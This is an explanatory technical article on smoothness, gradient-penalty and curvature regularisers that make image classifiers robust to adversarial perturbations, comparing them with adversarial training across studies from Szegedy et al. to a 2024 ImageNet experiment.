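# Smoothness and flatness regularisers for adversarial robustness

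## What does it mean for a classifier to be smooth, and why should that resist attack?

Smoothness and flatness regularisers are terms that researchers add to a classifier's training objective so that its output, or its loss, changes little when the input changes little. Most of the work concerns neural networks that classify images. It goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that, for every network they studied and every image they tried, they could make a copy that a person could hardly tell from the original but that the network got wrong. The best-known remedy is adversarial training, which trains the network on such altered images. A smoothness regulariser instead penalises large changes in the network's output or loss when a training image changes slightly.

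### Classifiers, attacks and accuracy

An image classifier takes a vector $x$ of pixel values and returns one score per class. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so $x$ has 3,072 coordinates, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_k$ are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest one. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the cross-entropy loss,

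$$\ell(x, y; \theta) = -\log p_y,$$

averaged over images $x$ with correct labels $y$. The loss is close to zero when the correct class has nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability falls.

Nothing in this objective concerns the inputs near a training image. Szegedy and colleagues showed that a neural network can label these inputs differently from the image, even though a tiny change to a picture does not alter what it shows. Many older learning methods assume that the label stays the same. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, distortions of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier and of a small neural network to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still got the right label. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, was a poor defence. Raising it to an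 extreme level in the linear classifier increased the average distortion needed to bring accuracy to zero from 0.062 to 0.14, but also raised test error from 7.4% to 20%.

To study such attacks one has to say how large a change may be. The convention is a perturbation ball around each input,

$$B(x, \epsilon) = \{\, x + \delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \,\},$$

where the radius $\epsilon$ is the largest size the change $\delta$ may have. There are three common ways to measure size. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. An L-infinity radius of 8/255, the usual choice on CIFAR-10, lets every pixel value move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. An adversarial example is a point inside the ball that the classifier gets wrong although it gets $x$ right.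 The norm is a crude stand-in for what people can see, and different norms allow quite different changes: moving all 3,072 coordinates by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 radius of 0.5 that is also common on CIFAR-10.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and radius, so a stronger attack can lower the figure but never raise it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gathers results for 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, all tested at radius 8/255 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. The models average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust one reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust. Undefended models have higher clean accuracy, up to 99.5%, but gradient-based attacks can cut such a network's accuracy to almost zero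 (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization*).

### The objective of adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defender's problem in the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \ell(x + \delta, y; \theta) \Big].$$

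In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed change to the input that raises the loss most. The defender chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change, which is the outer minimisation. If the loss is small at the true inner maximum, no adversarial example exists in the ball. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation.

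The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes a single step,

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x, y; \theta)),$$

and so moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

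$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\big( x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x^t, y; \theta)) \big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the point to the ball after each step. For an L-infinity ball, it clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value, and implementations also clip to the valid pixel range. PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball.

How close PGD comes to the true maximum loss has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The experiment cannot rule out a rare point with much higher loss that gradient steps never reach.

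PGD also takes a lot of computation, because each step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) still gives this as the reason multi-step adversarial training scales badly to large datasets and deep networks. This is one practical argument for a penalty that can do the same job with fewer gradient computations.

### How far a small change can move the loss

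Three derivatives describe how a network responds to its input. The input gradient, $g = \nabla_x \ell$, has one entry per pixel value and gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. The Jacobian gives the same kind of rates for a vector of outputs, such as the logits, with one row per output. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Its eigenvalues give the curvature, which is how fast the input gradient changes as the input moves. For a CIFAR-10 image the Hessian has over nine million entries, so practical methods never compute it in full.

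Derivatives at $x$ describe a function only in the immediate neighbourhood of $x$, whereas its Lipschitz constant covers a whole region. This constant is the smallest $K$ for which the output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in the input. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the standard result that, for a differentiable function with a single output on a convex region, $K$ equals the largest gradient norm in the region.

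The input gradient is enough for a first estimate of what an attacker can achieve. For a small change $\delta$,

$$\ell(x + \delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i \delta_i g_i.$$

Suppose that no coordinate may move by more than $\epsilon$. Each term of the sum is then at most $\epsilon |g_i|$, and it reaches that value when $\delta_i = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(g_i)$. The coordinates do not compete for a shared budget, so the attacker can take the best choice in all of them at once, and the greatest possible rise in the loss is

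$$\epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon \, \|g\|_1.$$

To first order, the L-infinity change of size $\epsilon$ that raises the loss most is the FGSM step, which raises it by $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of the input gradient.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, solved the same problem for a limit on any $L_p$ norm of the change. The rise is $\epsilon \|g\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The $q$-norm is the dual of the $p$-norm. Under an L2 limit, the best change points along the gradient, and the rise is proportional to the L2 norm of $g$. Under an L1 limit, the best change alters only the pixel value with the steepest slope.

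A linear score shows the size of the effect. Take $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ with 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01 and with arbitrary signs, and let each pixel value change by up to $\epsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.0314$. The gradient of the score is $w$, whose L1 norm is $3072 \times 0.01 = 30.72$, so the worst change moves the score by $30.72 \times 0.0314 \approx 0.96$. If every pixel value instead changes by $\epsilon$ with a random sign, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by $\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times 0.0314 \approx 0.017$, about 1/55 as much.

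This also explains why random noise in training is a weak defence. Goodfellow and colleagues compared versions of one kind of network on MNIST, at $\epsilon = 0.25$. Without any defence, the network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Adding a random $\pm\epsilon$ to each pixel during training left the error at 86.2%, and adding uniform noise left it at 90.4%. Training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%, though a multi-step attack might well have found more errors in this network.

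Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs, $d$. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) showed that the worst-case movement grows only as $\sqrt{d}$, because networks normally start training with weights that scale roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples $d$, so it would double the movement. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the result for a wide range of untrained networks and found in experiments that the pattern persists after training, though strong regularisation weakens it.

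### From a small slope to a stable answer

An attacker raises the loss in order to get a wrong label, so robustness depends on the margin as well as on smoothness. The margin is the gap between the logit of the correct class and the largest other logit. If the margin is $m$ at $x$ and has Lipschitz constant $K$ over the ball, no change smaller than $m/K$ can alter the label. For example, if the sign of the linear score above decides between two classes, an image with a score of 0.5 keeps its label under any L-infinity change below $0.5/30.72$, or about 4/255. An attacker can flip the label at 8/255.

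The ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant $K$ matters here, and $K$ alone means little. Halving every logit halves both the margin and $K$ without removing any adversarial examples. A classifier that gives all images the same scores is perfectly smooth but useless. A smoothness penalty therefore always accompanies the ordinary loss, which keeps the margins from collapsing.

The slope of the loss can also mislead when the classifier is confident. In logistic regression, the two-class version of the linear example, the input gradient of the loss is the weight vector times the probability of the wrong class. At a score of 5 that probability is about 0.7%, so the gradient of the loss is about 150 times smaller than the gradient of the score. A small input gradient can therefore reflect high confidence rather than low sensitivity. In deep networks this can lead to gradient masking, in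 which gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist.

The first-order estimate is exact for a linear score, but deep networks are not linear, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions closely matched measured damage, and that penalising the gradient helped even against multi-step attacks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested whether networks are linear around an input. Common networks are piecewise linear, and the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many linear pieces, more in FGSM directions than in random ones. The number of crossings does not measure how much the slope changes at each, so the first-order estimate could still be good. But Mądry and colleagues also found that the worst changes aligned less with the gradient at $x$ as the radius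 grew, and some even pointed against it. The gradient at $x$ probably accounts for much of the danger at small radii and less of it as the radius grows.

### The general form of a smoothness penalty

Putting the first-order estimate into the min-max objective removes the inner maximum. What remains is the ordinary loss plus $\epsilon \|\nabla_x \ell\|_1$, a plain gradient penalty. The wider family has the form

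$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, \ell(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \, R(x; \theta) \,\big],$$

where $R$ measures sensitivity around $x$ and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much it counts against ordinary accuracy. Members of the family differ in what $R$ measures, where it measures it, and in which directions.

A penalty can measure changes in the loss, which requires the correct label, or changes in the predicted distribution, which does not. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) define $R$ as the largest divergence between the network's prediction at $x$ and its prediction at any point within a small L2 ball around $x$, so unlabelled images can contribute to it. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) also compare predictions at two points, but do so to improve robustness. They argue that keeping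 these predictions close pushes the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, away from the data.

The amount of computation a penalty needs depends largely on where it is measured. A penalty on the gradient at $x$ needs no search, but it doesn't account for how the loss behaves further out. Xu and colleagues instead penalise the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball, and their penalty reduces to the pointwise one when the radius is zero. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) penalises the largest gap within the ball between the loss and its first-order approximation, and adds a term for the size of the slope. Both methods need an inner search like the one in adversarial training, though a few steps are enough for the linearity penalty.

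The directions a norm ball allows do not depend on what real images look like. In *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018) assume that real inputs lie near a surface of much lower dimension, the data manifold. They separately penalise changes in the classifier's output along that surface and perpendicular to it, with a weight for each.

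All of these penalties concern what happens when the input changes with the weights fixed. Weight-space flatness, which often goes by the same name, is how little the loss changes for fixed inputs when the weights change.

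## Does shrinking the gradient at the training points make a classifier robust?

The simplest smoothness penalty measures the input gradient only at the training images. It predates the discovery of adversarial examples in image networks by two decades. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, wanted networks to do better on new data. They reasoned that a small change to an input should not change the output, so they added a term that depends on the network's Jacobian to the training objective. Researchers later used the idea to defend against attacks, and for several years it did worse than adversarial training. In 2024 a penalty of this kind came close to adversarial training on ImageNet, a benchmark of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Much of the improvement appears to come from the networks' activation functions.

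### How double backpropagation works

In ordinary training, a forward pass computes the loss, and a backward pass applies the chain rule to find how the loss depends on each weight. Continuing the backward pass as far as the pixels gives the input gradient $g$. To train on a penalty such as $R = \tfrac{1}{2}\|g\|_2^2$, one also needs the derivative of $R$ with respect to the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta R = \Big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\top} g.$$

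The matrix in this formula has one entry for every pair of a pixel value and a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image and a network with ten million weights, that is about 30 billion entries. Software doesn't have to build this matrix. It backpropagates through the first backward pass, which gives the matrix's product with $g$ directly.

The second pass takes time and memory. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) found in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that it slightly more than doubled the training time per batch. Adversarial training with FGSM came closer to tripling it.

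### Penalising the slope of the loss

Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the squared L2 norm of the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and two other datasets of digits and letters, then tested each network on adversarial examples made for the others. The penalised networks resisted FGSM examples made for other networks, and at large radii they usually did better than networks trained on FGSM examples. They still seemed vulnerable to attacks that used the penalised networks' own gradients. Robust accuracy is normally measured against attackers who can use those gradients, so the result is much weaker evidence of robustness than it first appears.

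In a pilot study, Ross and Doshi-Velez also asked 11 people what the altered images looked like. The attacks kept changing each image until the network gave a chosen wrong answer. On MNIST, people agreed with the wrong answer for 16.4% of the images made against a penalised network and 2.0% of those made against an undefended one. Some of the attacks on the penalised network had therefore changed the digit itself.

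Simon-Gabriel and colleagues connected the penalty to adversarial training. Suppose that half of the training loss comes from clean images and half from copies with the worst change of size $\epsilon$. With the first-order estimate of that change,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(x+\delta) \;\approx\; \ell(x) + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|g\|_q .$$

For small $\epsilon$, mixing FGSM examples into the training data is thus equivalent to penalising the L1 norm of the gradient. Their experiments supported this. The penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez uses a squared norm, whose derivative shrinks along with the gradient, so it acts mostly on the images with the largest gradients. The norm here is not squared, so the penalty keeps acting on images whose gradients are already small.

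Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also noticed that gradient norms differed strikingly between training and test images. They suggested that a network's gradients may return to what they were like before training as inputs move away from the training set. If so, a low penalty on the training set does not guarantee small gradients on test images.

### Penalising the logits instead

The loss gradient can be small merely because the classifier is confident. One way around this is to penalise the Jacobian $J$ of the logits, which does not shrink just because the softmax saturates. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. They showed that, to first order, the L2 distance $d$ to the nearest wrong answer satisfies

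$$d \;\ge\; \frac{\min_{k \ne y}\,(z_y - z_k)}{\sqrt{2}\,\|J\|_F}$$

for a correctly classified image. The numerator is the margin. The gap between two logits closes no faster than the length of the difference between their two rows of $J$, and that length is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|J\|_F$.

Jakubovitz and Giryes added the penalty only in a second phase of training, because using it from the start lowered clean accuracy. They tested the network with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly linearises the network and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the average change needed to fool the network rose from 1.21% of the image's length to 3.42%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 88.79% to 89.16%. Adversarial training reached only 1.23% in the same test, which suggests that their version of it was a weak baseline. Their other attacks were FGSM and one that alters a few pixels,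 so the experiments don't show how well the penalty works against PGD.

Computing the full Jacobian norm takes one backward pass per class, which means 1,000 passes on ImageNet. A random projection reduces this to one. Let $v$ be a random unit vector with one entry for each of the $C$ classes. The average of $vv^\top$ is the identity matrix divided by $C$, so

$$\|J\|_F^2 = C \;\mathbb{E}_v\,\|v^\top J\|_2^2 .$$

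The vector $v^\top J$ is the input gradient of a single number, $v \cdot z$, so one backward pass computes it. The estimate for one image is noisy, but much of the noise averages out over a batch. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) reported that using a random projection instead of the full norm did not reduce accuracy. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) analysed the error and found that training with one projection per image gave almost the same network as training with the exact penalty.

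On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues' method reduced the average Jacobian norm on test images from 32.9 to 1.1. Clean accuracy was 99.0%, compared with 98.9% without the method. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual, and about twice as long for a larger network on CIFAR-10. They also reported significant gains in robustness to both random and adversarial changes.

### Why adversarial training looked better

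Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, made a more demanding comparison. They considered double backpropagation impractical for large networks and replaced it with a finite difference. For the squared L2 norm, with $d = g/\|g\|_2$ and a small step $h$,

$$\|g\|_2^2 \;\approx\; \left(\frac{\ell(x + h d) - \ell(x)}{h}\right)^2 .$$

One backward pass finds the direction $d$, and the method then holds it fixed. A second, ordinary backward pass uses the right-hand side to train the weights. On CIFAR-10 networks this was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation. Because the difference spans a short distance, it also penalises some of the loss's curvature over that distance.

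For L-infinity attacks, Finlay and Oberman penalised the squared L1 norm of the gradient. They attacked 1,000 images with four methods, one of which uses no gradients, and counted the most successful attack on each image. At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the penalised network had 41.3% robust accuracy, compared with 54.0% for a network trained on seven-step PGD examples. The penalised network was more accurate on clean images, at 91.0% against 83.7%, and trained in 5.2 hours instead of 12.1. At 2/255, its robust accuracy was less than two points below that of the best adversarially trained network. Finlay and Oberman described adversarial training as slightly better, by about 5%, but the gap was almost 13 points at the larger radius.

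Their ImageNet networks, trained with a squared L2 penalty, were much less robust. Even though they counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the network's top five guesses, the accuracy of the most heavily penalised network fell from 89.7% on clean images to 47.2% at 2/255 and 4.1% at 8/255. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network to compare it with, because training one would have taken too long.

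Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, were more pessimistic. They penalised the L1 norm of the output Jacobian in three MNIST networks and attacked with FGSM at radius 0.3. The networks kept 45%, 6% and 30% accuracy under the heaviest penalty, and Seck et al. concluded that the penalty alone was not enough. Combining it with adversarial training helped in some settings but not all. They also repeated an older objection that a penalty on infinitesimal changes constrains the network only very near the training examples, while an attacker can move a finite distance.

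Researchers also had good reason to distrust any defence that worked by shrinking gradients, even one that withstood gradient-free attacks. Finlay and Oberman recount that several earlier defences aimed to make gradients small, and that later attacks exposed them as gradient masking. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, is a clear case. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the gradients of distilled networks often vanished numerically, so FGSM left the image unchanged and the network appeared robust, but adversarial examples made for other networks still fooled it.

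### The 2024 result on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, returned to the plain penalty with a modern network. They used a Swin transformer, a type of image network that compares patches of a picture with one another inside local windows. Their training objective was

$$0.8\,\ell(x) \;+\; 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1 ,$$

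with $\epsilon = 4/255$. The constant $\sigma = 0.225$ is there because the network receives rescaled pixel values, so $\epsilon/\sigma$ is the radius in the network's own units. Apart from the factor 1.2, the second term is therefore the first-order estimate of how much an attacker can raise the loss. Relative to the ordinary loss, it counts 1.5 times as much as it would in a first-order version of the min-max objective.

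They trained only on natural, unattacked images and computed the penalty by double backpropagation. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on three-step PGD examples with a leading recipe. Both runs started from a network others had pretrained on clean images, and both lasted 100 epochs (passes through the training set). The table gives accuracy in percent, measured under AutoAttack wherever a radius is listed.

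| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| L1 gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| PGD-3 adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

At a radius of 4/255, the penalty reached about 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with slightly better clean accuracy. A somewhat larger penalty weight raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy. The gap between the two methods is smaller at lower radii, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that adversarial training might have done better if they had trained it for those radii.

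Each batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 2.94 seconds with adversarial training and 0.75 seconds with ordinary training. Training with the penalty therefore took about 63% as long as adversarial training, close to the ratio of 5 passes to 8 expected from counting operations.

Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, and doubling the number of steps in its other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02%. The network kept 54% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack and 63.59% on examples transferred from the adversarially trained network. If its gradients had been masked, one would expect the transferred examples to do more damage than the direct attack, as they did with distillation.

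The old objection about finite distances is still partly right. The two robust networks had gradients of about the same size at the clean images, but along the path of an attack, the penalised network's gradient grew faster and its loss ended up higher. This is consistent with the 4.5-point gap at 4/255. Still, constraining the network only at the training images produced a great deal of robustness some distance away, which we would not expect from the objection.

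On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a smaller network reached 77.74% clean and 39.60% robust accuracy with the penalty, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% with adversarial training. Both robust accuracies are far below the 53% average of the published robust models that Bunzel collected, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well either method can do at its best.

### Why the activation function matters

A neural network applies a simple function to each unit's value between layers. The traditional choice is the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which makes the logits piecewise linear in the input. Swin transformers use the GeLU, a smooth curve of similar shape. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that this difference explained why the penalty had worked so much better for them.

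To test it, they took a trained ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and replaced its ReLUs with GeLUs or with SiLUs, another smooth function. The swap reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained the altered networks for three epochs and did the same with the ReLU version. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs, either with the gradient penalty or on PGD-3 examples. The table shows accuracy in percent, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

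| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | PGD-3, clean | PGD-3, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Changing from ReLU to GeLU added 23 points of robust accuracy under the penalty but only one under adversarial training. The ReLU network's clean accuracy also collapsed, so training had failed, rather than just producing a network that looked robust but wasn't.

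A single ReLU unit shows how this can happen. Let $f(x) = \max(0, x + b)$, where $b$ is a trainable weight, and penalise the squared slope. The slope, and therefore the penalty, is 1 if $x + b$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. Lowering $b$ far enough would switch the unit off and remove the penalty. But the derivative of the penalty with respect to $b$ is zero in both cases, so gradient descent on the penalty does not move $b$. With a GeLU, the slope changes gradually with $b$, so gradient descent can use the penalty's derivative to adjust $b$.

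In a deep ReLU network, the input gradient depends on the weights and on which units are on. Double backpropagation accounts for the weights but treats the on-off pattern as fixed. Every training step can flip some units, making the input gradient jump in a way that the computed derivative does not capture. Ordinary training is much less exposed to this problem because the loss itself does not jump when a unit switches. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that because the penalty is not differentiable at the switches, following its gradient is not guaranteed to reduce it. Their experiment shows that the choice of activation matters a great deal, but they did not test this explanation separately.

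Some gradient penalties can work with ReLU networks. Finlay and Oberman used these networks and obtained 41.3% on CIFAR-10. Their finite difference compares two values of the loss, and for a fixed direction both values change continuously with the weights, which may have helped them avoid the worst of the problem. The strength of the penalty also matters, since the ReLU network in the 2024 test failed at a penalty weight high enough to rival adversarial training.

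Besides smooth activations, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, such as Adam, and a small learning rate at the start of training, when the gradient norm changes drastically. Without these, even smooth networks collapsed. Jakubovitz and Giryes and Seck and colleagues also used ReLU networks, so their disappointing results are weaker evidence against the penalty than they once seemed.

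### Changing the direction of the gradient

Robust and ordinary networks differ in where their gradients are large, as well as in how large they are. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured edge strength at each pixel (how sharply the brightness changes) and compared it with the size of the loss gradient. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation was −0.44 for the ordinary Swin transformer and +0.57 for both robust ones. The robust networks were most sensitive along edges, while the ordinary network was most sensitive in flat regions.

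They then tested whether this pattern could itself produce robustness. They trained the network to align the input gradient of a class logit with the map of edges, without penalising the gradient's size. They measured alignment by cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. The network reached 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The latter is about 60% of what adversarial training achieved.

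This result is surprising for a method that neither attacks the images nor directly limits the gradient's size. However, aligning a gradient with an edge map might also shrink it indirectly, so the experiment does not prove that direction matters independently of size. The method was also sensitive to what was aligned. Training made no progress when the loss gradient was aligned instead of a logit gradient. When absolute values were aligned, the network met the target with gradients whose signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel, but it was not robust.

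In *DeepDefense*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025) broadened the idea by aligning the gradient with the image's own features in several layers. They regard edge alignment as a special case. If the gradient is parallel to the input, a change perpendicular to the input does not alter the loss to first order. With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, they report beating adversarial training by up to 15.2% under APGD, a stronger relative of PGD. But the alignment carried over poorly to new images. When they aligned only the first layer, the cosine in that layer averaged 0.94 on training images and 0.47 on test images. At a cosine of 0.47, the perpendicular part of the gradient is 88% as long as the whole, so the first-order argument can explain little of the robustness they measured.

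*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) concerns attacks on explanations of a network's answer rather than on the answer itself. It treats an explicit Jacobian penalty as effective but computationally intensive, and recommends relying instead on the way ordinary training can limit curvature by itself.

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, use no input gradients. Their method uses the pattern of active ReLUs, which the forward pass already provides, to find a few input directions in which the network is especially sensitive, then penalises the network's response along them. Removing those directions from adversarial changes reduced the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 25.42%.

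Johnson and Rim tested the method only on MNIST, so their results don't directly show whether the ImageNet result will hold up. The method matched 40-step PGD training for changes of up to 1.2% of the image's L2 length, with less than an eighth of the computation. For larger changes PGD training did better, as one would expect if the directions describe the network only near the original image.

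## Why penalise curvature or departure from a straight line?

The gradient at a training image describes how fast the loss starts to rise, but the loss can bend upwards further out in the perturbation ball. Even in the successful 2024 ImageNet experiment, the penalised network's gradient grew faster along an attack's path than the adversarially trained network's did. Two earlier methods penalise this bending. CURE (curvature regularisation) penalises the change in the input gradient over a short step, and LLR (the local linearity regulariser) penalises departure from a straight line anywhere in the ball. The success of these methods seemed to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

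### How much damage curvature can do

Close to $x$, a second-order approximation adds the effect of curvature to that of the slope:

$$\ell(x + r) \approx \ell(x) + g^\top r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r .$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used it to estimate the length of the smallest L2 change $r^*$ that fools a two-class classifier. Such a classifier is right as long as its loss stays below a threshold, which is $\log 2$ for cross-entropy. Let $c$ be the distance from the current loss up to that threshold (the loss margin), and let $\nu > 0$ be the largest eigenvalue of $H$. A change of length $\alpha$ raises the loss by at most $\|g\|\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2$, and it has to raise it by $c$ to succeed. Solving the quadratic for $\alpha$ gives a lower bound:

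$$\|r^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right).$$

For an upper bound, suppose the attacker moves along $u$, the direction of greatest curvature. The loss then rises by $|g^\top u|\,\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2$, so the same formula applies with $|g^\top u|$ in place of $\|g\|$. The table shows both bounds for a loss margin of 1, $\|g\| = 1$ and $|g^\top u| = 0.5$.

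| Curvature $\nu$ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The gradient at $x$ is the same in all three rows, yet at a curvature of 12 the attacker may need to go only a third as far as on a straight slope. A perfect gradient penalty, which would make $g = 0$, would raise that distance only to $\sqrt{2c/\nu} = 0.41$, a gain of less than 0.1. Removing the curvature instead would raise it to 1.

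These bounds hold for the quadratic approximation, not the network, so they explain why curvature should matter but do not guarantee how the network behaves on a real image.

### What adversarial training does to the curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues came to curvature by asking what adversarial training changes. They took ResNet-18 networks (a small convolutional design) already trained normally on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and trained them for 10 or 20 more epochs on adversarial examples made with DeepFool. Starting from trained networks helped them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of a full training run.

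They compared the eigenvalues of the input Hessian before and after, averaged over 100 test images. This takes some care with ReLU networks. Their logits are piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of the logits are zero almost everywhere, although the slope changes from one piece to the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measured how much the gradient changes over a finite step $h$ in a direction $z$:

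$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}.$$

In the ordinary networks, a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. Adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduced the large ones. The effect is also visible in how much an attacker gains from taking more steps. The next table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 4/255.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Fine-tuned network |
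|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| DeepFool | 11.0 | 57.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5 | 57.2 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2 | 56.9 |

A single step along the gradient's sign leaves the ordinary network with 38% accuracy, and an attack that can change direction between steps reduces that to nearly zero. For the fine-tuned network, the difference between the two attacks is only about four points. Its loss is close enough to linear that following the gradient at the image already does most of the damage an attacker can do. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note the mild paradox that simple attacks work about as well as complex ones on the more robust network.

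### The CURE penalty

Low curvature and robustness could have been correlated because of something else in adversarial training. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature without training on adversarial examples. A natural penalty is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$, which equals the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ over random Gaussian directions $z$, but each direction needs another backward pass, and most directions have almost no curvature to remove.

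They looked instead for one direction with a lot of it. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43, and after adversarial fine-tuning it averaged 0.90. Two random directions in so many dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.02. The gradient is thus a good guide to where the loss bends most. Because they were defending against L-infinity attacks, they used its sign, scaled to unit length:

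$$z = \frac{\text{sign}(g)}{\|\text{sign}(g)\|_2}, \qquad R = \big\|\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

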